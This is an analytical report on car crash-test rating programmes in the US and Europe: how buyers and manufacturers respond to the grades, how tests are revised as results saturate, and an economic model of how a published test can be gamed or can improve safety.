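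Volvo's own corner tests were little help to someone choosing between a Volvo and a Lexus in 2011, because nobody had published results for the Lexus from the same test.

To compare two cars, a buyer needs results from the same test configuration, the same dummy and the same grading scale. If one manufacturer ran its test at 38 mph and another at 40, the first car would have about 10% less energy to absorb for its weight. Different dummies might register different injuries in the same crash, and two companies might grade the same result differently, one as "excellent" and the other as "adequate". Even if every company told the truth about its own car, the buyer wouldn't know which car was safer.

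A common test lets a buyer who knows no engineering compare two grades and lets a fleet manager demand the same minimum grade from every bidder. An insurer can check the grades against its own records. *Crash Test Dummies?* (Pruitt and Hoffer, 2004) found that injury claims were highly correlated with IIHS ratings among cars in the same market class.

The economist Sheehan-Connor (2022) argues that manufacturers provide too little safety when buyers can't judge it, and that crash tests partly correct this. But buyers also need the results in a usable form. According to *Using Safety Labels to Make Cars Safer*, in Issues in Science and Technology, even diligent buyers struggle to combine scattered facts into an overall judgement. The article describes an expert committee's proposal to label every new car with a single crashworthiness rating.

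### What buyers say and what they know

*Consumer Survey about Vehicle Choice* (McCartt and Wells, 2010) reports a telephone survey of 928 licensed drivers that IIHS commissioned. Interviewers first asked an open question about what drivers would look for in a new vehicle. Only 21% mentioned safety, while 43% mentioned fuel economy. When interviewers then read out a list of factors, 86% called safety very important, second only to quality and reliability. In a Consumer Reports (2010) survey, 64% of car owners placed safety among the most important factors, more than chose any other.

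Many drivers had seen ratings, but few knew much about them. In the IIHS survey, 78% had seen crash-test information, and two-thirds of those, or about half of all drivers, had found it useful in choosing a vehicle. Only about 7% of all drivers named IIHS as a source of ratings, and 14% could name their own vehicle's rating. Interviewers reached about half the households they called, and 28% of those took part, so the sample may overrepresent people willing to talk about cars.

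Interest in safety doesn't always determine which car people choose. *Public opinion surveys on occupant crash protection* (Lund and Williams, 1982) found that 90% of new-car owners and prospective buyers were somewhat or very interested in crashworthiness ratings. But when they were asked to choose among 32 hypothetical cars, each described by ten characteristics, the make influenced their choices most, followed by price and fuel economy. A committee of the National Academies concluded from the available surveys that buyers mostly use safety to narrow their choice among specific models. This is a modest role, but crash-test grades are also most reliable for comparing similar models.

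### Showrooms and web traffic after new ratings

IIHS asked car dealers what happened after it published small-overlap grades. For Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, interviewers spoke to managers at 206 of the 314 US Volvo dealerships, two to three weeks after the S60 earned its good rating. In 2013, Cicchino surveyed 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships after the Subaru Forester earned a good rating and the Jeep Patriot a poor one. Nearly half of the Volvo dealers and three-quarters of the Subaru dealers reported more interest in the model with the good rating. IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* compares sales in the week after each announcement with sales in the week before:

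| Model | Small-overlap grade | Change in the model's sales | Change in the brand's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo S60 | Good | +41% | +18% |
| Subaru Forester | Good | +14% | +11% |
| Jeep Patriot | Poor | −2% | About zero |

These figures are weak evidence of a lasting effect because they come from the dealers themselves and cover a single week, and weekly sales can change for many reasons. When IIHS published its first ratings of crash-prevention systems in September 2013, sales fell at every brand it surveyed, including those with the top rating. Sales of models with rated systems fell 41% less than sales at Hyundai, which had no rated system, but one brand is a poor basis for comparison. The Patriot's result also suggests a poor grade may cost a manufacturer little in the short term.

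Brumbelow's *Web Traffic on IIHS.org Vehicle Rating Pages* examines visits to the pages of 160 models during 2015. A model with ten times the sales of another typically had only about 2.2 times the visits. The Volvo S60 ranked 114th in sales but 11th in visits. In the fifth week after IIHS released small-overlap grades for midsize SUVs, visits to those models' pages were still 28% above their level before the release.

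Good grades did not consistently attract more visits than bad ones, but models that lost Top Safety Pick, the award IIHS gives for good results across several tests, had 16% fewer visits by the fifth week. Brumbelow could not tell what visitors later bought, and some were probably looking up cars they already owned.

### What happened to sales and share prices

In the early years of the IIHS ratings, NBC's *Dateline* broadcast the institute's crash tests to a national audience. Pruitt and Hoffer tested whether this publicity affected the market and found no effect on market shares or the manufacturers' share prices. They suggest that the way the programme presented the tests may be part of the reason. Few studies have examined share prices, and this one is more than 20 years old.

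Newer studies of sales do find an effect. Separating the rating's effect from that of everything else about a car is hard, since a manufacturer that builds strong cars may also build attractive ones. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, used the changes IIHS makes to its award rules almost every year. In 2015, an acceptable grade in the driver-side small-overlap test was enough for Top Safety Pick, but in 2016 a car needed a good grade. A car with an acceptable grade could therefore lose the award without becoming less safe. If its sales then fell relative to other cars, the loss of the award was probably the cause.

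Duong and Scott estimated that the award raised a model's sales by about 11%, using Texas registrations of more than 5 million new vehicles from 2014 to 2019. That would increase a typical model's market share from 0.6% to about 0.66%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from almost nothing to about 25%. It also includes the effect of advertising, because manufacturers and dealers promote the award. As a check, the researchers applied the rules from earlier years to the same cars and found no significant effect on sales, as expected if buyers were responding to the current award. They also analyzed the government's five-star rating in a similar way, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether the effect was statistically significant.

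Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, reached a similar conclusion from monthly national sales between 2013 and 2017. After accounting for price, size, fuel economy and other features, they found that buyers favoured cars with the IIHS award but did not seem to respond to the more detailed grades for individual tests. A good small-overlap grade may therefore sell cars mainly by helping them win the award.

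Liu and colleagues also found that driving habits alone made drivers of award-winning cars about 22% less likely to die, which suggests how much careful drivers could lower a car's death rate and make the car look safer than it is.

### Buyers switching and manufacturers redesigning

Manufacturers responded much more than buyers did, and the evidence for their response is stronger. IIHS reports that about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating in the small-overlap test at first, and virtually all did by 2023. Buyers switching to better-rated cars could account for little of that rise. If 10 of every 100 cars sold had a good rating, and the rating raised their sales by 11%, their market share would rise to only about 11%. Nearly all the rest of the improvement had to come from changes to the cars on offer.

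The timing of redesigns supports the same conclusion. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014), a conference summary of Sheehan-Connor's research, found that manufacturers redesigned unusually many vehicles in 1995, the year IIHS began its ratings. Before then, newer designs did no better in the test than older ones, but results steadily improved among vehicles designed afterwards. Cars with good ratings also became more common in a national household survey, but this doesn't show that buyers were seeking them out, since manufacturers were also building more of them.

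Liu and colleagues found further signs that manufacturers were working towards the grades. In a given year, 14% of newly redesigned models won the IIHS award for the first time or regained it, compared with 3% of other models. In the side test, many cars fell just inside the limit for a better grade on two of the four measurements the researchers examined closely. If manufacturers had ignored the limits, the results should have been spread more evenly on both sides.

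Manufacturers may still redesign cars to attract buyers, even if few buyers switch. Suppose that a small-overlap redesign costs about $27 per car, as Singh estimates, and wins the award for a model that sells 200,000 cars a year. Suppose also that sales then rise by 11%, or 22,000 cars. The redesign would cost about $6 million across all 222,000 cars, so it would pay for itself if each extra sale earned about $270. This leaves out the engineering work and anything else the car needs to win the award. The extra sales would also come from rivals, so the gain would shrink as they won the award too, but a manufacturer without the award could then lose sales.

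What manufacturers believe about buyers may matter as much as what buyers do. Adrian Lund, then president of IIHS, said that carmakers improved their vehicles "because they know consumers are paying attention". But Pruitt and Hoffer found no effect on sales from the televised tests during the period when manufacturers were improving their designs. Companies may have been protecting their reputations, or responding to effects on sales too small for the researchers to detect.

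The best-known European example is the Rover 100, which earned one star out of four in Euro NCAP's first tests in 1997. RAC's *What is Euro NCAP?* says Rover stopped making it a year later because sales had plummeted. The AA's *Euro NCAP crash tests* says the car left the market within months. A single car can't show how buyers usually respond to a bad rating, and neither account separates the effect of the rating from other reasons for falling sales.

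The AA also recalls that manufacturers said no car could ever earn four stars, and that the Volvo S40 earned them five months later. This proved the manufacturers wrong, but the S40's result can't have been a response to the first ratings, because five months is too short to design a new car.

### Where comparisons between grades fail

Ratings are comparable only within the same version of a test. The AA advises buyers to compare Euro NCAP ratings directly only if the cars come from the same era, because programmes make their tests harder as cars improve. According to VOI's *The Importance Of Car Collision Ratings*, the number of cars that Euro NCAP assessed fell from 73 in 2022 to 18 in 2023, partly because manufacturers had hurried to get ratings before stricter rules took effect. A buyer who compared the stars of a 2022 car and a 2023 car could therefore have favoured the one rated under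 the easier test.

Buyers can compare frontal crash ratings only between vehicles of similar weight. In 2015, the 2,600-pound Honda Fit held the IIHS award and the 5,600-pound Ford Expedition did not, but the Fit's driver would not necessarily be safer if the two collided. Duong and Scott found that in two-vehicle crashes in Texas, each extra 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raised the risk of a death by about 31% of the average risk. Side and rollover grades can be compared across weight classes.

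Leaving weight out of the ratings may be better for society, even though it gives each buyer less information. Heavier vehicles protect their own occupants but put other people in more danger. Duong and Scott estimated that if the award counted weight, each extra 1,000 pounds would raise demand for a vehicle by about 20%. Buyers would then choose heavier vehicles to protect themselves from other people's heavy vehicles, and the resulting deaths would cost other drivers about $213 million a year. These estimates depend on many assumptions, and the 20% is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

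When nearly all cars earn the top rating, as they now do in the small-overlap test, the rating no longer helps buyers choose. But even among cars that win a more selective award, safety can differ widely. Liu and colleagues used crash-test measurements to predict driver deaths for each car model. The middle half of award winners had predicted rates of about 6.8 to 8.5 deaths per million vehicles every three months, compared with an average of just under 10 for cars without the award.

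The researchers then simulated showing buyers a precise safety score instead of the award. In the simulation, buyers switched to safer cars and driver deaths fell by about 7%, or 5% once manufacturers had adjusted their prices. A simple award could achieve about half of the 7% reduction if it went to the same number of cars as the current one, but to those with the lowest predicted death rates. The IIHS rules give the award to a car that barely meets every requirement but not to one that is excellent overall and misses a single requirement. The simulation assumes that buyers would understand the score and care about it as much as they do about the award, and that manufacturers would not change their designs.

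## The record of test revisions in the United States and Europe

Manufacturers change their designs to earn better grades, and in time nearly every car earns the top grade. A rating programme then has to decide whether to keep the test unchanged, make it harder, extend it to another seat or drop it. IIHS has done each of these at least once since 1995. The US government has changed its tests far less often, and Euro NCAP has committed to new rules every three years.

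### What happened to each IIHS test

| Test | First year | First results | Later results | What IIHS did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | 1995 | Most marginal or poor | Almost 90% good after 12 years | Added a rear passenger in 2022 |
| Side | 2003 | Few did well | Nearly all good within 18 years | Made the crash harder in 2021 |
| Roof strength | 2009 | Few did well | Nearly all good within 13 years | Ended the test in 2022 |
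| Small overlap, driver's side | 2012 | About 10% good, 40% poor | Two-thirds good after 5 years, nearly all within 12 | Combined with the passenger's side in 2024 |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | 2017 | 10 of 13 good | Nearly all good within 7 years | Combined with the driver's side in 2024 |
| Harder side test | 2021 | 1 of 20 good | 5 of 6 good in October 2026 | Still in use |
| Moderate overlap with rear passenger | 2022 | 2 of 15 good | 2 of 6 good in October 2026 | Still in use |

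Several of these periods are upper limits, because IIHS reports that virtually every new model had a good rating by the time it updated or ended a test, but ratings may have reached that level years earlier. Ratings in the moderate-overlap test had nearly reached it by 2007, and IIHS did not change the test for another 15 years.

Grades rose faster in the small-overlap test than in the moderate-overlap test. Five years after the small-overlap test launched, two-thirds of current models had good ratings, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). Only about a quarter did at the same point in the moderate-overlap test. One likely reason for the faster rise is that the small-overlap grade counted towards the IIHS award from 2013, a year after the first results.

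The roof test ended for a different reason. IIHS pressed an angled metal plate onto the roof to measure how much force it could bear, and stopped in 2022 because federal standards had become similar. Every new vehicle had to meet the upgraded federal standard by model year 2016, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Officially Retires Outdated Roof Crush Rule*, so IIHS kept testing for about six years after that. Once a legal minimum covers what a saturated test measures, a rating programme can spend its money on something else without letting old weaknesses return.

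The passenger-side test is the only one in the table that most cars passed from the start. IIHS had tried it on small SUVs in June 2016 and announced that it might add passenger-side protection to the criteria for its award. Sixteen months later, it graded 13 midsize cars and found none with a poor or marginal structure. Many had improved passenger airbags that seemed to suit both the IIHS test and an oblique test that the government was considering. Becky Mueller, who developed the IIHS test, concluded that "some manufacturers were paying attention". That is plausible, but midsize cars may have been better than small SUVs even before the announcement.

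The faults that remained were mostly in the restraints. In the Chevrolet Malibu and the Volkswagen Passat, both rated marginal, the passenger dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the dashboard. The Mazda 6 earned a good rating although its hinge pillar moved inward 9 inches on the passenger's side, compared with 5 inches on the driver's.

### A harder side crash and a second dummy

By 2021, SUVs had become heavier, and the barrier in the IIHS side test no longer resembled those on the road. IIHS replaced the 1,500 kg barrier travelling at 31 mph with a 1,900 kg barrier travelling at 37 mph, which carries about 80% more energy. Of the first 20 small SUVs it tested, only the Mazda CX-5 was rated good. Nine were acceptable, eight marginal and two poor, although nearly every new car at the time had a good rating in the old version. The harder test revealed differences between cars that had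 shared the top rating, but it tested for the same kind of weakness.

In 2022, IIHS revised its moderate-overlap test by adding a small dummy in the seat behind the driver, while keeping the same speed and barrier. Front belts by then had pretensioners, which tighten them in a crash, and load limiters, which then let them give slightly, but many rear belts had neither. IIHS researchers had found that in vehicles from model year 2007 onwards, a belted person in the back was 46% more likely to die in a crash than one in the front. This was because the front seat had improved much faster, not because the rear seat had become more dangerous.

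Of the first 15 small SUVs tested in the new version, two were rated good, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor. Manufacturers had designed for this type of crash since the 1990s. As with the passenger-side corner, protection was weakest where nobody had been measuring it. For 27 years, protecting people in the back had not improved a vehicle's rating.

### A quick fix: the 2026 Nissan Kicks

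Nissan's redesigned 2025 Kicks, a small SUV, earned a poor rating in the rear-seat version of the test. IIHS (2026) reports that Nissan then changed the rear belts, and that cars built after June 2026 earn a good rating and the Top Safety Pick award. Potter adds in *Only One Of These Crossovers Passed The IIHS's Updated Crash Test* that the changes included the load limiters and the rear seat.

A seat belt can reduce the average force on a passenger by letting them move forward while stopping. Suppose a 50 kg passenger stops from 40 mph while the car's front crumples by 1 metre. The average force needed is 50 × 17.9² / (2 × 1), or about 8,000 newtons. If the belt lets the passenger move forward another 20 cm, the average falls by a sixth, to about 6,700 newtons. If it lets them move too far, though, their head would reach the seat in front, so engineers have to choose the limit carefully.

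Nissan earned a good rating within about two model years of the redesign, without having to rebuild the car's structure as manufacturers had for the small-overlap test. The timing suggests that the poor grade, which ruled out the award, prompted the change. Real passengers about the dummy's size should benefit. The result is weaker evidence that a heavy man in the same seat would be protected, because a belt that gives way at a force suited to a small woman may let him move too far.

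Cars built earlier still have the old belts. A buyer of a used 2026 Kicks will have to check when Nissan built it, because cars from that model year can have different ratings.

New cars still get different ratings in the rear-seat test. IIHS published the new Kicks rating with those of five other vehicles, and all six earned good ratings in the small-overlap test. In the rear-seat test, the Kicks and Volkswagen Jetta were rated good, the Toyota RAV4 acceptable, its plug-in hybrid version marginal, and the Audi Q3 and Chevrolet Trailblazer poor.

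### The US government's slower pace

NHTSA began its frontal test in 1979 and added a side barrier test in 1996, rollover assessments in 2000 and 2003, and a side pole test in 2011. It has since recommended some crash-avoidance systems, but dates the last major upgrade of its ratings programme to model year 2011. In 2022, Jennifer Homendy, the head of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, wrote to NHTSA that the programme was close to irrelevant. Streetsblog NYC's *Feds Take Baby Step Towards Maybe Possibly Improving the Car Safety Rating* (2023) recounts her objection that a car with no collision-prevention technology could still earn a top rating.

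In November and December 2024, NHTSA announced two additions for model year 2026. One was an assessment of how badly a car's front would injure a pedestrian. The other covered four driver-assistance systems: blind spot warning, blind spot intervention, lane keeping assist and automatic braking for pedestrians. In April 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers and suppliers, asked for a delay of at least a year. NHTSA granted one year in a Federal Register notice of 22 September 2025, which sets out the industry's four reasons:

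- NHTSA had not published the procedure for the pedestrian test, so manufacturers could not tell whether their cars would pass.
- Technical questions remained open, and a company that tested early might have to pay for the same tests again if the procedure changed.
- Manufacturers had less than a year to redesign cars, buy equipment and book test facilities.
- The new results would be pass or fail, which would not help buyers compare different levels of performance.

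NHTSA accepted the first three as valid reasons for delay. It also wanted time to finish its own trial tests and build two databases. But it rejected the idea that most cars should pass on the first day, because a rating is supposed to reward the companies that are ahead.

NHTSA agreed that graded ratings would be useful but pointed out that safety systems had spread under its pass-or-fail results. About 6% of vehicles had a forward collision warning system that met its criteria in 2011, when it began recommending the technology, and 92% did by 2023. Automatic braking to prevent or soften a crash went from under 5% of vehicles in 2017 to over 80% of 2023 models. NHTSA can't take full credit for these increases, because IIHS had been rating such systems since 2013.

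The pedestrian results came out in September 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* lists 102 models from 10 manufacturers that met the criteria. It gives no count of failures or of models whose makers submitted nothing, so we can't judge from the number of passes how hard the test is.

By then, NHTSA had proposed further changes in a notice of 17 August 2026. It would remove two tests, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), including the "fishhook", a sharp turn one way and then the other that shows whether a vehicle's wheels lift off the road. NHTSA would rely instead on a similar manoeuvre in its legal standard for stability control. It would keep the rollover rating that it calculates from a vehicle's shape. The calculation divides half the distance between the left and right wheels by the height of the centre of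 gravity. A vehicle with wheels 1.6 metres apart scores 1.45 if its centre of gravity is at 0.55 metres, and 1.14 if it is at 0.7 metres. A vehicle with a lower score tips more easily.

The other test checks whether a side airbag would hurt someone sitting too close to it. TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, a summary of the proposal, reports NHTSA's view that both tests have achieved their original goals. PRIA's account gives more specific and less favorable reasons for dropping the airbag test: the results are hard to reproduce and have not matched injuries in real crashes, and manufacturers have to submit data for up to 30 positions per vehicle. If the results don't match injuries, it is hard to know how much good the test did, but that is also a sound reason to drop it.

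In the same notice, NHTSA revises its ten-year plan to cover 2026 to 2035. Graded ratings for crash-avoidance technology would come a year later than planned, and updated crash and overall ratings two years later. Assessment of systems that detect a drowsy driver would begin with model year 2036. The delay also affects the oblique frontal crash, which is related to the small overlap. NHTSA was already considering a test for it in 2017, and its *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations*, which covers 2024 to 2028, still lists the test as a possible addition.

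Michiel van Ratingen, the secretary general of Euro NCAP, told WardsAuto that American officials are "hamstrung by being a government regulatory body" whose decisions have to pass through Congress. He runs a rival programme, and his explanation doesn't fit the 2025 delay very well. NHTSA itself postponed that update after a letter from the industry, partly because it had not finished its test procedure. Still, a government agency has to consult more formally than a private institute. When NHTSA proposed adding automatic braking for reversing cars in May 2026, it extended the comment period by 30 days at the industry's request.

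Ratings can partly make up for slow legislation, but only if they are updated faster than the law. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that NHTSA has proposed delaying the legal deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. The ratings programme already gives credit to 2026 models that pass its tougher braking test, so buyers can find cars with better systems long before the law requires them.

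### Euro NCAP's 2026 rules

Euro NCAP's new rules took effect in January 2026, and Euro NCAP (2025) calls them its largest revision since it introduced the overall star rating in 2009. Cars now get a score out of 100 for each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and help after a crash. The weakest stage determines the number of stars, although manufacturers can shift a few points between neighbouring stages. Further revisions are due in 2029 and 2032. Euro NCAP published this schedule in November 2022, so manufacturers had more than three years to prepare for the 2026 rules.

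Saturation is only one reason for the changes. A test can also become less like real crashes as cars change, even if its rules stay the same. Cars tested between 2012 and 2018 weighed 1,453 kg on average, and those tested between 2019 and 2025 weighed 1,803 kg, according to Ellway, Sandner and colleagues in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. The trolley that represents the other car in a frontal crash still weighs 1,400 kg, and its weight will increase to 1,550 kg in 2029.

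### More bodies and more speeds

A full crash test destroys a car, so Euro NCAP could not afford one for every combination of passenger and speed. It uses sled tests and computer simulations to cover combinations that its full frontal tests leave out. In a sled test, engineers mount the seats, belts and airbags on a platform and jolt it as a crash would, without wrecking a car.

| Severity | Method | Driver | Front passenger |
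|---|---|---|---|
| 35 km/h | Full crash | Small woman | Average man |
| 35 km/h | Simulation | Average man | Small woman |
| 50 km/h | Full crash | Average man | Small woman |
| 50 km/h | Sled | Average man | Large man |
| 50 km/h | Simulation | Small woman | Average man |
| 56 km/h | Sled | Large man | Small woman |
| 56 km/h | Simulation | Small woman | Large man |

The slow crash can reveal a problem that the faster ones can't. A belt stiff enough for a large man at 56 km/h may press too hard on a frail woman at 35 km/h, so to do well throughout the table, a manufacturer needs restraints that adapt to the person and the crash. Ellway and colleagues report that many serious injuries happen at fairly low speeds, and that older people run about twice the risk of younger ones. For the small female dummy at 35 km/h, a car earns no chest points once compression reaches 34 mm, at which a 65-year-old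 would have about a 50% risk of serious injury.

The manufacturer runs the two sled tests and all the simulations. Before the simulations count, the virtual dummies must pass a qualification procedure, and the engineers compare two simulated runs with the sled tests to check that the model is accurate enough. The sled tests and simulations together are worth 10 of the 40 points for frontal crashes, and the full crashes are worth the other 30.

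This check is strongest near the conditions in which the sled ran. The sled test with a small female passenger runs at 56 km/h, but it helps validate a simulation at 35 km/h. A load limiter that moves a lot in the faster crash may hardly move in the slower one, so a model could be accurate at 56 km/h and wrong at 35 km/h. The full crash at 35 km/h partly guards against this because it has the same two dummies in opposite seats.

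Euro NCAP also collects simulations with human body models, which represent bones and soft tissue instead of a dummy's metal and rubber. It plans to start scoring these simulations in 2029. The models could represent people for whom no frontal crash dummy exists, such as a woman of average size.

### Predictions that Euro NCAP can check

Since 2013, Euro NCAP has let manufacturers predict how hard a pedestrian's head would strike each point on a grid covering the front of the car. It tests some of the points to check the predictions. In 2026, it began letting manufacturers predict the dummy's readings in full crash tests as well.

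Euro NCAP divides each measurement into colour bands from good to poor and allows a manufacturer's prediction to be off by a quarter of a band's width. Suppose a band for chest compression is 8 mm wide, so the tolerance is 2 mm, and the manufacturer predicts 24 mm. If the test gives 25 mm, Euro NCAP scores the car on the predicted 24 mm, but if it gives 27 mm, Euro NCAP uses the measured value.

Ellway and colleagues explain that this avoids disputes over the natural variation in crash test results. But it also seems to reward slightly optimistic predictions. A company whose own tests average 25 mm can predict 24 and will often get the better figure. If the official result falls outside the tolerance, the company gets the measured value, as it would have without a prediction. The possible gain is limited to a quarter of a band on each measurement, which could change a close result but not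 give a dangerous car a safe rating.

The far-side test covers a driver thrown across the car by an impact on the opposite side. The manufacturer submits a catalogue of simulations, and from 2026 Euro NCAP chooses at random which of them to compare with physical tests. If 10 of 20 simulations were badly wrong and Euro NCAP picked two, it would find at least one bad simulation about 76% of the time. If only one were wrong, it would find it 10% of the time. Random checks of this size would therefore usually catch a model that is wrong in general but miss a single error.

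IIHS made a similar compromise in 2017, when it began accepting manufacturers' own video and data for passenger-side ratings and checking them with occasional audit crashes. This let more cars compete for the award than IIHS had time to test itself.

### Robustness layers

Engineers can tailor automatic emergency braking to a test more easily than a steel pillar, because they can tune it to recognise a particular target at a particular speed. Palao, Schram and colleagues acknowledge in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that systems tuned to a narrow set of test conditions can score highly and then do worse when those conditions change in small, realistic ways.

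Researchers for Euro NCAP tried such changes on four cars. In one scenario, an adult dummy walks into the car's path from the far side of the road. The researchers repeated this with traffic cones beside the road, a parked car nearby, a speed bump, a dark dress, two pedestrians instead of one, and slight steering movements by the driver. Some cars that had scored well in the standard version braked much less effectively. Changes in the target's speed, direction or starting position caused problems most often, but a few cones or a partly hidden pedestrian also caused them for certain cars. Four cars are too few to show how common the problem is, and the published results are qualitative.

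Euro NCAP's 2026 rules respond partly by widening the range of conditions in each scenario. The old rules had four cases for a car that brakes in front of the one being tested. The new rules have eleven speed combinations and seven points of impact, which could give up to 77 cases. About 80% of the points for frontal and lane-departure collisions come from a standard range of conditions, and 10% from an extended range with higher speeds or smaller overlaps.

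The remaining 10% comes from Euro NCAP's "robustness layers", controlled disturbances that testers add to an otherwise standard test. Some affect the system's decisions and control, such as a target that moves slightly faster or at a different angle. For these, the manufacturer predicts how the car will perform. Euro NCAP picks one layer at random for each scenario and adds it to the track tests that check the predictions. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails the layer for that scenario. Cars can earn robustness points only in scenarios where they already have at least half the points for the standard range.

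Other layers, including rain, fog, dirt, low sun and unusual clothing, affect what the car's sensors can see. Testers can't schedule fog, so Euro NCAP relies mostly on evidence from the manufacturer's own driving data, though it can ask for track tests of some conditions, such as darkness or glare from headlamps. Palao and colleagues admit that the programme is "not fully independent" here and describe the arrangement as transitional.

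The incentive is still small. Of the 100 points for crash avoidance, 60 are for frontal collisions and 20 for lane departures, so a car that failed every layer would lose about 8 points. Palao and colleagues accept that such a car could still get a moderate to good rating, and expect to give robustness more weight later.

### From test points to ranges

In *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, Smy quotes a Euro NCAP official on why the rules had to change. The official says a company that gets paid to deliver five stars will optimise its car for five stars, which he calls "the downside of Euro NCAP". He wants to replace "single point optimisation", in which engineers perfect the car for one tested condition and ignore the rest, with evaluation of a whole domain.

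For 2029 and beyond, Euro NCAP plans to have manufacturers declare the range in which a system works, such as its speeds, angles and points of impact. Euro NCAP could then assess performance anywhere within that range, probably with more simulation and testing on real roads. The official expects the same approach to spread to crash protection. The options that Ellway and colleagues list for side impact tests in 2029 include choosing the struck side at random and varying the impact point and seat position. IIHS already chose the side at random in its roof test, but a crash test that varied all three would be new.

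A range also has limits, and a manufacturer can ignore whatever lies beyond them. Testing at speeds between 20 and 80 km/h would not reveal a fault that appears only at 100 km/h. Similarly, choosing the speed of the 40% offset test at random would not have revealed the small-overlap weakness, because changing the speed does not move the barrier outside the frame rail. Testers would have had to vary the overlap as well, and they would first have had to think of doing so.

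### What revision costs

Tests must be repeatable, which limits how much a rating programme can vary them. If two cars are tested under different random conditions, the one with the lower score may just have had the harder test. Euro NCAP therefore sets tight limits on each disturbance and left out some it had researched because laboratories could not reproduce them reliably.

Even a fixed test can give erratic results. In Euro NCAP's side tests, the dummy's arm sometimes presses on its top rib. Ellway and colleagues report that a tiny change in the arm's position can double that rib's compression from about 20 mm to 40 mm, which raises the estimated risk of chest injury from zero to 50%. Manufacturers have found ways to lift the arm clear of the rib, and the problem has influenced their side airbag designs. Lifting the arm improves the score but doesn't necessarily protect anyone. Euro NCAP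 now allows a different assessment of the top rib if the manufacturer can show that the arm caused the reading and that a human body model doesn't show the same danger. Similar variation in the rib readings of its frontal dummy has kept Euro NCAP from adopting chest measures that it considers more lifelike.

Testing more conditions also costs more. Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025, so one extra full crash test per vehicle would wreck more than 120 cars a year. Using simulation and manufacturers' data avoids most of that expense but makes the programme depend on the companies it grades. Spot checks reduce that dependence if Euro NCAP keeps paying for enough of them.

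Manufacturers' need for lead time is a stronger argument for a fixed schedule than for infrequent revision. The American manufacturers objected that they had less than a year's notice and that the test procedure didn't exist yet. Euro NCAP revises its rules far more often but gives years of warning and phases in some requirements. For example, the minimum score for fitting child seats is 7 points in 2026 and 2027 and 8 from 2028. The drawback is that a company with three years' notice of a published test can spend that time designing specifically for that test.

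Each revision also makes older grades harder to interpret, as Menon (2026) warns American owners in *That Top-Tier Safety Rating On Your 10-Year-Old Car*. The average car in the European Union is about 12 years old. If Euro NCAP keeps to its cycle, it will have introduced four new sets of rules by the time a car rated in 2026 reaches that age.

Programmes can preserve some comparisons between older and newer cars when they revise a test. NHTSA gives a car that passes its new braking test credit for the older, easier tests, so a buyer can still compare it with an earlier model on those. This works only if the new test is a harder version of the old one. It wouldn't work for a new test of rear-seat protection, because a car's grade for protecting the driver doesn't show how well it would have protected someone in the back.

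The most direct way to compare old and new cars is to crash them under the same conditions, but each comparison destroys two cars. In 2026, IIHS drove a 1996 Chevrolet Blazer and a 2026 model into each other in a version of the moderate-overlap test. The new car's cabin stayed intact, and its driver would probably have walked away with bruises. In the old car, the dashboard and steering column ended up in the dummy's lap, and the dummy's head came off. One crash was enough to show the effect of thirty years of changes, but it might take many to compare cars built only three years apart.

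## Theory: when a published test improves safety and when it is gamed

Rating programmes have to decide how much of a test to publish, how much to leave to chance and when to change it. The history of crash testing has examples of each choice but doesn't show when each one works. Two results from economics and one from statistics help explain this, although they come from work on teachers, speeding drivers and machine learning competitions.

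### Rewarding one of two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employers who pay for several tasks but can measure only some of them. In one example, a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, so teachers may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity or clear writing. In crash testing, the manufacturer is in the teacher's position, and the extra sales from a good rating are the pay.

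The outcome depends on how the tasks affect each other's cost. They compete if work on one raises the cost of the other, for instance because both need the same engineers. They complement each other if work on one lowers the cost of the other, as when a stronger cabin helps in several kinds of crash. The teaching example also assumes that people do some unmeasured work without extra pay. For instance, a manufacturer might protect people in an untested crash to avoid lawsuits.

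Suppose a manufacturer puts *a* units of effort into a tested crash and *b* units into an untested one, at a total cost of ½*a*² + ½*b*² + *cab*. The number *c* is positive if effort on one crash makes effort on the other more expensive, and negative if it makes it cheaper. The manufacturer adds effort to each crash until the reward for another unit equals its cost, which is *a* + *cb* for the tested crash and *b* + *ca* for the untested one.

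Suppose c is 0.5 and each unit of effort on either task earns the manufacturer 6 without a rating. The manufacturer puts 4 units into each, since 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. A rating raises the reward for the tested task from 6 to 9 per unit. The manufacturer then increases its effort on that task to 8 units and cuts its effort on the untested task to 2 (8 + 0.5 × 2 = 9, and 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6). The untested task still earns 6 per unit, but work on it costs more because the engineers are busy on the tested one.

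If c is −0.5 and each unit earns 2 without a rating, the manufacturer again starts with 4 units of each. The same rating now increases effort on both tasks.

| | Effort on the tested crash | Effort on the untested crash |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 4 | 4 |
| Rating, tasks compete | 8 | 2 |
| Rating, tasks complement each other | 8 | 6 |

Nobody can tell from the grades which case applies, because protection in the tested crash improves equally in both. Stronger cabins seem to have been partly complementary, since cars that did well in the small-overlap test also tended to have less intrusion in NHTSA's oblique research crash. Reinforcing only the driver's side did little for the passenger's side and took engineering time that could have been spent on it.

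The weak front corners of cars before 2012 may fit neither pattern. A test can divert effort from a problem only if someone is already working on it. If few manufacturers besides Volvo were working on them, the moderate-overlap test had little effort to divert, though it could still have discouraged the others from starting.

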